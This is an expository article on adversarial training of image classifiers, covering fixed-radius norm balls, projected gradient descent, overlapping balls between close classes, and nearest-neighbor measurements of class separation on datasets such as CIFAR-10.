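# Adversarial training with fixed-radius norm balls when classes lie close together, and shrinking the radius late in training

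## Background on adversarial examples and training within a norm ball

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network for images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change its prediction. At each training step, an algorithm searches near each example for the change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered example with its original label. The search usually covers all inputs within a fixed distance of the example, and that distance is the same for the whole dataset.

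### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, returns a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, contains color pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to lower a loss, which is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The gradient of the loss contains one derivative per weight, which the training algorithm uses to determine which way to move that weight.

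The same calculation works on the input. Holding the weights fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels shows which way to move each pixel to increase the loss, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and coauthors found that changes of this kind, too small for people to see, could alter a good network's predictions. They called the altered inputs "adversarial examples" and noticed that other networks, trained on different data, often misclassified them too. In the best-known case, described in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after an invisible change, "gibbon" with 99.3%.

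Researchers still disagree about why such small changes are enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Adding a change η to the input x moves the output from w·x to w·x + w·η, where w is the vector of weights. An adversary who may change each value by at most ε shifts the output most by moving every value by exactly ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. With n weights of average size m, the output then shifts by εmn. For 3,072 values and an ε of 0.03, that is about 92m. If the weights are all about equally large, a random change of the same size typically shifts the output only about one fifty-fifth as much (1/√3,072), because its effects mostly cancel out.

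Goodfellow and colleagues observed this difference between random and worst-case changes in experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate between 86% and 91%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

The linear account fits deep networks less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear across the whole change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a proof that does rely on near-linearity, but for networks with random weights. It considers convolutional networks, a common architecture for images,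 whose output is a single number with the sign giving the class. With high probability, that number is at most a constant a in size, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient barely changes within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient over that distance therefore moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the sign. For an input x with d values, the distance is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. With 3,072 values, that is roughly 2% of the input's length, times a constant.

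Andrew Ilyas and coauthors offer a different explanation, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* summarizes. They argue that networks learn patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. They trained a network only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels, such as birds altered to register as bicycles and labeled as bicycles, and it still did well on ordinary photographs. This does not conflict with the proof for random networks, since a network could be fragile before training and also learn fragile patterns during it.

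### Norms and the perturbation radius

A norm measures the size of a change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²). The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in the chosen norm. The norm ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, which is a round ball in the ℓ2 norm and a cube with sides of length 2ε in the ℓ∞ norm.

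On CIFAR-10, the usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. Of the 186 robust networks compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 98 are in this category and 20 are in the category for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The denominator is 255 because images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the training code divides by 255. A radius of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image may move independently by as much. If all 3,072 values move the full eight levels, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 could change one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over two levels each.

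Goodfellow and colleagues argued that, for "problems with well-separated classes", a classifier should give the same answer to inputs that differ by less than the precision of the data. An 8-bit image, for example, discards differences below 1/255 of the pixel range. The usual radius, 8/255, is eight times that precision, so it has to be justified on the different grounds that images this close together still show the same thing.

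### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss, E the average over the data, and S the set of changes the adversary can make, in practice a norm ball of radius ε. The inner maximization is over changes to each image, with the weights held fixed, and its solution is the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is over the weights, and its goal is a low average loss under these worst-case changes. If S contains only the zero change, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If the loss is low at the worst point of the ball around an image, it is low everywhere in that ball, and no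 allowed change can fool the network on that image.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when it serves as an attack. On CIFAR-10 they used a radius of eight levels and seven steps of two levels each. One round of training goes like this:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of images and moves each to a random point inside its ball.
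2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every value two levels in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
3. It projects the result back into the ball. In the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping any value that has moved more than eight levels from the original.
4. It repeats the gradient step and the projection until it has taken seven steps.
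5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and the original labels, and updates the weights to lower that loss.

The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write the gradient step and the projection as one formula, with α for the step size:

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)), x − ε, x + ε )

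If the random start moves a red value of 120 to 117, and raising the value always increases the loss, the first five of the seven steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step takes it to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, and it ends at 128 again after the seventh. For an ℓ2 ball, the projection instead shortens the whole change to length ε whenever it is longer than ε.

The weight update is based on Danskin's theorem. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input, so the algorithm does not have to account for how the worst input shifts as the weights change. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. Later work on CIFAR-10 commonly uses ten PGD steps. In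 *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training iteration then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Nobody can search a ball in 3,072 dimensions exhaustively, so researchers run the strongest attack they have at a stated radius and count the examples on which it fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%.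 Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Ordinary training gives no protection at this radius. A standard network in Salvatore and colleagues' paper had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Weak attacks make a defense look more robust than it is, so researchers commonly test defenses with AutoAttack, a combination of three attacks that use the network's gradients and one that uses only its outputs. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense. In the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, Francesco Croce and coauthors explain that they chose AutoAttack because, in a large study, it found lower accuracy than almost all of the original evaluations had.

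The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, according to Bunzel, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. The newest of the robust networks on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Two methods from the autumn of 2026 score slightly higher. *DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% under AutoAttack for a noise-based addition to networks that were already robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized network without adversarial training, but it uses the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the leaderboard's. Smaller networks trained with less compute score much lower. The best fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reaches 50.45%.

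Robust networks also have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel reports an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The comparison does not show how much of the larger gap comes from classes that resemble each other.

Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible at this radius for any network. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the strongest network. The ball of radius 8/255 around some CIFAR-10 images therefore contains images that a person would put in a different class.

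### Class manifolds and two assumptions about the ball

Photographs of cats differ in pose, lighting, fur and background, but they vary far less than 3,072 independent numbers could. Researchers therefore often assume that the natural examples of a class lie on a class manifold, a low-dimensional surface that curves through the space of all possible inputs like a curved sheet of paper in a room. For the CIFAR-10 classes, Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 10 dimensions when they count the directions in which the images vary appreciably, and about 20 when they use the distances between neighboring images. These estimates are rough and the manifold is an idealization, but both figures are far below 3,072.

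Almost every direction out of a photograph leads off its class manifold, toward images that no camera would produce and that ordinary training doesn't include. Salvatore and colleagues sampled the images that a standard network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence and found that they spread over about 3,060 dimensions. A set with that many dimensions passes close to nearly every image, including photographs of other classes. The figure was about 250 for the most robust networks, and across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, though a simplified geometric model gives the same relation between dimension and distance.

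If each class lies on a manifold, adversarial training requires the model to assign one label to all points within ε of that manifold. Whether the regions for two classes overlap depends on the class separation, which is the smallest distance between an example of one class and an example of the other.

The usual method, fixed-radius adversarial training, makes two assumptions about these regions. The radius is uniform: every example gets the same ε, whether the nearest example of another class is close by or far away. The shape is isotropic, in the sense that the ball treats all input directions alike and ignores how the data are spread. (Strictly, only the ℓ2 ball is the same under every rotation; the ℓ∞ cube extends much farther at its corners than at the centers of its faces.)

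The min-max objective requires neither assumption. Mądry and colleagues treat S as a modeling choice that should capture which images look alike, and regard better notions of similarity as important future work. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues mention alternatives such as small rotations, translations, and changes that barely alter another network's internal features. Researchers also adapt the radius to the dataset, using 0.3 for MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, and about 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They seldom vary it within a dataset, although a cat picture that closely resembles a dog picture might need a smaller ball than other cat pictures do, or a region that is narrow toward the dog pictures and wide in every other direction.

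When two classes are separated by less than 2ε, the radius-ε balls around their examples can overlap, and a network trained on them may stop distinguishing the classes. One proposed remedy is radius annealing, which lowers ε toward zero over the last part of training. The main alternatives fit the radius to each example.

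## How a fixed ball erases the boundary between close classes

### Three classes on a line

Suppose every input is a single number and three classes are equally common. All examples of class A are at 0, all of class B at 1.00 and all of class C at 1.04. Ordinary training easily reaches a clean accuracy of 100% with one boundary at 0.5 and another at 1.02.

In one dimension a norm ball is an interval, so with a perturbation radius of 0.1, B's ball runs from 0.90 to 1.10 and C's from 0.94 to 1.14. The two balls overlap from 0.94 to 1.10. The adversary can move an example of either class to any point z in the overlap, and the correct answer is still the example's original class. The classifier receives only z, so it returns the same probabilities whether the correct answer is B or C.

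A short calculation gives the cost of this conflict. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Let q_B be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to B anywhere in B's ball, and q_C the lowest that it gives to C anywhere in C's ball. Because z lies in both balls, neither number can exceed the corresponding probability at z, and the probabilities at z add up to at most 1:

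q_B + q_C ≤ p_B(z) + p_C(z) ≤ 1

Two non-negative numbers with a sum of at most 1 have a product of at most 1/4. The average worst-case loss on B and C is therefore

½(−log q_B − log q_C) = −½ log(q_B · q_C) ≥ −½ log ¼ = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The loss reaches this bound only when q_B = q_C = ½, for example when the classifier gives B and C one half each everywhere from 0.90 to 1.14. Class A adds almost nothing to the loss because its ball ends at 0.1, far from the others, so the classifier can give A a probability close to 1 there. The average loss over all three classes is about 0.46, compared with 1.10 (log 3) for a classifier that gives every class one third everywhere.

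Keeping the boundary at 1.02 gives a much higher worst-case loss. A classifier that is 90% confident in B to the left of 1.02 and in C to the right classifies every unperturbed example correctly, with a loss of 0.11. But the adversary can move B to 1.03, where its probability is 10% and the loss is 2.30, and can do the same to C from the other side. At 99% confidence, the worst-case loss is 4.61. Adversarial training thus penalizes a correct boundary, and the penalty grows with the classifier's confidence.

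At a radius of 0.1, the best classifier cannot distinguish even the unperturbed examples. The classes are only 0.04 apart, so each example lies inside the other's ball, and the best classifier assigns probability one half to each class at both 1.00 and 1.04. At a radius between 0.02 and 0.04, it can still tell the unperturbed examples apart. With ε = 0.03, for example, the balls overlap only from 1.01 to 1.03. The lowest possible worst-case loss is still log 2, but a classifier can reach it by assigning one half to each class inside the overlap while predicting B at 1.00 and C at 1.04 with near certainty. The overlap therefore lowers robust accuracy but need not lower clean accuracy.

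The conflict ends when ε falls below 0.02. At ε = 0.019, B's ball stops at 1.019 and C's starts at 1.021. A boundary at 1.02 then classifies every point in both balls correctly, and the worst-case loss can come as close to zero as the classifier's confidence allows. So two classes conflict once the radius reaches half their separation, and the conflict forces the best classifier to confuse the unperturbed examples once the radius reaches their full separation.

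The same reasoning works for any number of examples. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) represents a two-class dataset as a "conflict graph", with one node per example and an edge between two examples of different classes whenever their balls overlap. The pair B and C forms a graph with one edge. The worst-case probabilities of two examples joined by an edge can sum to at most 1. Minimizing the average of −log q under these constraints gives the lowest loss that any classifier can reach on those examples.

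With more than two classes, overlaps between pairs of balls do not fully determine the lowest achievable loss. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), who study the error rate in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, therefore also record which larger groups of balls share a point. For cross-entropy, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* that the worst-case probabilities of the correct classes in any such group sum to at most 1. When three balls overlap in pairs but have no point common to all three, a probability of one half for each correct class satisfies every constraint and gives a loss of log 2. A common point lowers the best value to one third each and raises the loss to log 3.

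García Trillos and García Trillos also note that the best classifier is not unique, because the worst-case loss does not depend on predictions at inputs outside every ball. In the example, the classifier can predict anything at 0.5.

### When one class is more common

The outcome can be worse when the classes differ in size. Suppose A makes up one third of the data, B one half and C one sixth, so that B is three times as common as C, and the radius stays at 0.1. On B and C together, the classifier now minimizes −¾ log q_B − ¼ log q_C, still with q_B + q_C ≤ 1. The solution is q_B = ¾ and q_C = ¼, which are the two classes' shares of their combined data, and the loss is 0.56. Bhagoji and colleagues also obtain the class shares as the solution whenever a whole group of examples is in conflict.

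At both 1.00 and 1.04, the classifier now gives B the highest probability, so it never predicts C. The same would happen if B outnumbered C by only 51 to 49. Clean accuracy is still 83%, because A and B make up five sixths of the data. Lowering the threshold for C would not separate B from C, because the output is the same for both classes.

The loss function determines whether C keeps any probability. Under cross-entropy, C must keep some, because the loss goes to infinity as the probability of a correct class goes to zero. Under the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, the best choice here is to give B all the probability and C none. García Trillos and García Trillos find this difference across a family of loss functions, where those that stay finite at zero probability can remove a class from the output completely.

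Real classes are spread out and often overlap even without an adversary. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. In one example, three such classes lie side by side on a line and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unperturbed data, assigns an interval to the middle class. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower error under attack than the Bayes classifier.

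If the middle class's interval is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every example of that class out of it. The interval then protects none of them and makes the neighboring classes easier to attack, so removing it improves the classifier. Dobriban and colleagues prove that among classifiers that cut the line at two thresholds, the best one gives the middle class either an interval wider than 2ε or no interval. A tiny change in the class proportions can therefore switch the best classifier from a wide interval to none. In ordinary classification, the interval instead shrinks gradually to zero.

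When the two classes are Gaussian, neither disappears so abruptly, but robustness magnifies the effect of unequal class sizes. Suppose the classes have means −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the class at +1 makes up 20% of the data. The Bayes classifier's boundary is at 0.69. By the theorem of Dobriban and colleagues, the best robust boundary at a radius of 0.5 is at 1.39, beyond the rare class's mean. The classifier then gets 35% of unperturbed rare examples right, down from 62%. If the two classes are equally common, both boundaries are at 0 and robustness does not reduce clean accuracy.

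*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) compares the Bayes classifier with the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes. The Bayes classifier becomes more accurate as the classes become less balanced, because guessing the larger class is correct more often. Under certain conditions, a slight imbalance instead lowers the clean accuracy of the best robust classifier.

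### When the ball has the wrong shape

In more than one dimension, a single radius can be small compared with the spread of the data in one direction and large in another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this mismatch in a model with two equally common Gaussian classes. The classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable. It then classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

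The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. The corresponding Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), measures each direction in units of the data's standard deviation along it, whereas the ℓ2 ball uses the same unit in every direction.

An example with two features shows the effect. The first has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The second predicts the class better, because its means lie three standard deviations from zero instead of one. The ordinary classifier gives it 30 times the weight of the first and reaches a clean accuracy of 99.9%. An ℓ2 adversary with a radius of 0.285 can move the first feature by less than a third of a standard deviation but the second by almost three, and reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 68%.

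Adversarial training leaves the estimated means unchanged and inflates the estimated covariance. For a direction with true variance s, Ilyas and colleagues derive the learned variance

s_r = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

The number λ depends on the radius ε. At ε = 0, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns s. For small ε, 1/λ grows roughly like √ε. The adversary makes an example less probable by pushing it away from the mean of its own class, so the learner fits data that are more spread out than the original data, especially in the narrow directions. As ε grows, the learned covariance blends with the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction.

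In the two-feature example, a radius of 0.285 corresponds to 1/λ = 0.1. The variance of the first feature rises from 1 to 1.19 and that of the second from 0.01 to 0.137, nearly fourteenfold. The second feature now gets only 2.6 times the weight of the first. Clean accuracy falls to about 96% and accuracy under attack rises to about 83%. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes a slightly different adversary, whose changes have an average squared length of ε². The difference disappears in high dimensions. The model is also simpler than training a real classifier, since it fits the distribution of the inputs rather than the probabilities of the labels.

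Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that shows which features survive. Take a linear feature f(x) = aᵀx/‖a‖_Σ, scaled to have variance 1, and labels y of +1 or −1. The feature's average agreement with the label under attack is

E[y f(x)] − ε ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the agreement without an attack. In the second term, ‖a‖* measures how far an adversary with radius 1 can move aᵀx, and ‖a‖_Σ measures how much aᵀx varies in the data. The second feature is better without an attack, but at a radius of 0.285 its agreement drops from 0.95 to 0.05, which makes it almost useless. The first feature's agreement drops only from 0.71 to 0.51.

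For an ℓ2 adversary, ‖a‖* is the Euclidean length of a. For an ℓ∞ adversary, it is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries, which can be very large when a classifier combines thousands of weak features.

### Weak features that an ℓ∞ adversary can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a dataset to demonstrate this weakness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, independent Gaussians with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

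With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. This makes it more accurate than the strong feature, so ordinary training uses it.

An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class. This moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so classifying by their average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot flip it. The shift across all the weak features has an ℓ2 length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, which is the distance between the two class means in those features. With more weak features, η can be smaller and the same attack works at a smaller radius.

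After the shift, the weak features of one class have the same distribution as the other class's weak features without an attack. Relying on them for clean accuracy therefore lowers accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that at ε ≥ 2η, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). For p = 95%, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% robust accuracy. They also prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the weak features zero weight, so clean and robust accuracy are both 95% in this example.

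Their CIFAR-10 networks show a similar trade-off. Clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, 89.6% after adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. This decline fits the theory but does not confirm it, since it could also come from a network that is too small or from training that stops short of the best solution.

### Limits for every classifier and failures of training

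The log 2 bound and the bound of Tsipras and colleagues apply to every classifier. A larger network, longer training or more data cannot overcome them, because the adversary can make one class look exactly like another. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues does not support such a broad conclusion. They also describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds it while ordinary training does not. A mismatch between the ball and the data therefore does not prove that accuracy has to suffer.

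Comparing a network's training loss with the lowest possible loss shows how much of the loss is unavoidable at a given radius and how much comes from the network or its training. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, at an ℓ2 radius of 5. No classifier can get a worst-case loss below 0.40 in that setting. A standard 18-layer network reached 0.45 and a 101-layer network reached 0.42, so most of their loss was unavoidable. Training the 18-layer network on labels that reflected the best achievable probabilities also lowered its loss to 0.42.

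The gap was far larger on CIFAR-10. For cats and horses, the pair tested, the unavoidable loss was zero up to an ℓ2 radius of about 4, well above the commonly used 0.5. Overlapping balls around the training images therefore cannot explain a loss at radii below about 4. The gap is wider still for the error rate, whose minimum Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had worked out earlier in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019).

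A limited model family can blur two classes before their balls touch. In the example with B at 1.00 and C at 1.04, a perfect classifier exists for any radius ε below 0.02, but it has to switch from B to C within a gap of 0.04 − 2ε. To be 99% confident at the inner edge of each ball, the log-odds between the classes have to change at a rate of at least 4.6/(0.02 − ε), which is 230 per unit of input at ε = 0 and about 920 at ε = 0.015. A network that cannot change its output that quickly has a high worst-case loss on B and C.

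Finite data can also hide a conflict. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, two examples of different classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, so balls with a radius of 0.06 around them do not overlap. A sufficiently flexible classifier could therefore fit the training set with zero worst-case loss, but the bound would still apply on new examples. Bhagoji and colleagues similarly found that, for samples from two overlapping Gaussians, the minimum loss calculated from the sample was lower than the true minimum, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions.

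The radius at which adversarial training starts to differ from ordinary training also depends on the amount of data. In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) prove that for linear regression with d features and n examples, this radius is of the order of √(d/n). Well below it, the two kinds of training give nearly the same model. Well above it, if d is not small compared with n, the learned weights shrink toward zero and the model predicts zero for every input. This happens because small weights limit how much a strong adversary can change the predictions. Close classes play no part, since regression has no classes. For a network on CIFAR-10, they use training losses to estimate the corresponding radius at about 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the usual value. They present this estimate as a diagnosis, not as a recommended radius.

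With few examples, adversarial training can lower the robust accuracy it is supposed to raise. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for data on which a perfect robust classifier exists. The first coordinate of each input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all other coordinates are noise. The adversary changes only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the sign of that coordinate always gives the correct class. The training set has fewer examples than dimensions, and the learner picks the linear classifier that keeps the closest training example as far from the boundary as possible.

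The learned weight on the first coordinate is proportional to r − 2ε, the separation that remains after the attack. The weight on the noise is proportional to 2γ, where γ measures how well the noise alone separates the training examples. In high dimensions a few examples are easy to separate by their noise, so γ is large. As the training radius grows, the classifier relies less on the first coordinate, which separates the classes, and more on chance patterns in the training noise. It becomes harder to fool by changes to the first coordinate, but it makes so many more errors on unperturbed inputs that its robust error rises. For r = 12, noise with a standard deviation of 1, 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples, their formula gives a robust error at radius 4.5 of roughly 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training at that radius.

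Clarysse and colleagues observed the same reversal on CIFAR-10 with an adversary that covers a two-by-two-pixel square. Adversarial training led to a higher robust error than ordinary training when the models were trained on small subsets of the training data, and to a lower one when the subsets were large. Their proof covers attacks aimed at the informative coordinate and attacks within small balls in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. It does not extend to the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of standard adversarial training, where an attack may put most of its perturbation into coordinates unrelated to the class.

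## How to measure whether classes are too close for a given radius

Two classes conflict once the perturbation radius reaches half the distance between them. Measuring the distances between examples of different classes therefore shows whether a radius is too large for those examples, and does not require a trained network.

### The nearest-neighbor procedure

1. Choose the norm that the adversary will use, and scale and resize the images exactly as the training code does. Resolution matters for the ℓ2 norm: repeating every pixel to double an image's width and height doubles the ℓ2 distances between images but leaves the ℓ∞ distances unchanged.
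2. For each training example, find the closest training example with a different label. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, which gives about 1.1 billion pairs to compare.
3. For each test example, find the closest training example with a different label.
4. Plot both sets of distances as histograms, mark ε and 2ε, and look at the images in the closest pairs.
5. Shuffle the labels at random and repeat the search. The result shows what distances to expect when the labels carry no information about the images.

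If training uses randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images, the search should include such copies, because the adversary's balls surround them too.

If an example's nearest neighbor from another class is more than 2ε away, the example does not conflict with any example in the search. As with classes B and C on the line, a distance between ε and 2ε limits robust accuracy but not clean accuracy, while a distance of ε or less limits both.

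In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) say that a trade-off becomes unavoidable when the radius reaches the full distance between the closest examples from different classes. However, the limit on robust accuracy begins at half that distance.

The share of examples with a neighbor of another class within 2ε matters as well as the minimum distance between classes. If that share is 1%, the overlaps lower the best achievable robust accuracy on the measured examples by at most one percentage point. In the ℓ∞ norm, pairwise distances are enough to find every overlap, because the balls are cubes with parallel sides, and if every two cubes in a group overlap, they all share a common point. In the ℓ2 norm, balls that overlap in pairs may have no point common to all of them.

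### Measurements on four image datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues ran exact nearest-neighbor searches in the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine broad classes). The table gives the smallest distance between differently labeled images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

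| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Training to training | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, and on MNIST they would still do so at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 levels in at least one of their 3,072 values, so balls around images from different classes first touch at a radius of about 27/255. SVHN has the smallest distance relative to 2ε, 24 levels compared with 16. The ratio for Restricted ImageNet is large mostly because its radius is small, little more than one level. At 8/255, its smallest distance would be about three times 2ε instead of 18 times.

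An earlier calculation by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal supports this. For two CIFAR-10 classes and an ℓ∞ adversary, the lowest error any classifier can reach is zero for radii up to about 0.2.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on such data, and they construct one in their proof. This classifier predicts the class that contains the point nearest to the input. If the classes are at least 2r apart and the adversary moves an input by less than r, the moved input is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct.

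To check that common network architectures can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well as the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. When they adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network without the test images, it classified about 93% of the training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images. They therefore attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to poor generalization and call the trade-off "not intrinsic". Li and Li (2024) cite Yang and colleagues' measurements in a later theoretical paper, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, to justify assuming that the radius is much smaller than the distance between classes.

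### Duplicates and wrong labels

The minimums in the table leave out a few images. SVHN contains one picture twice, labeled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other. Its next closest pair is a 5 and an image plainly mislabeled as a 1. Yang and colleagues therefore removed three of the 73,257 training images. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three pictures that appear under both the cat and dog labels, and two very noisy images.

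Labeling errors make classes look closer than they are. A single image that appears twice with different labels makes the smallest distance zero, so every radius seems too large. A mislabeled image lies among the images of its true class, so the search returns a distance within one class as a distance between two. Looking at the closest pairs usually reveals these errors. Removing them takes judgment, because an image that people find hard to label may lie where two classes really meet, and deleting it would hide the problem the search was meant to find.

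A safer measure is how many examples must be removed before the rest are separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports this for 13 non-image datasets. Eight were already separated, although any gap between classes, however small, counted as separation. The other five became separated after 3%, 12%, 17%, 21% and 32% of their examples were removed. Most of these five had features reduced to yes-or-no values, which can make examples of different classes nearly identical, so that no positive radius is safe for them.

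### Datasets with more classes

Risse and colleagues measured the distances between classes in six datasets after removing duplicates and corrupted examples. In Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest images from different classes are 0.27 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, the same as in the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images they examined. Part of the reason the distance is no smaller with 200 classes may be that a Tiny ImageNet image has four times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so two images are more likely to differ strongly in at least one value.

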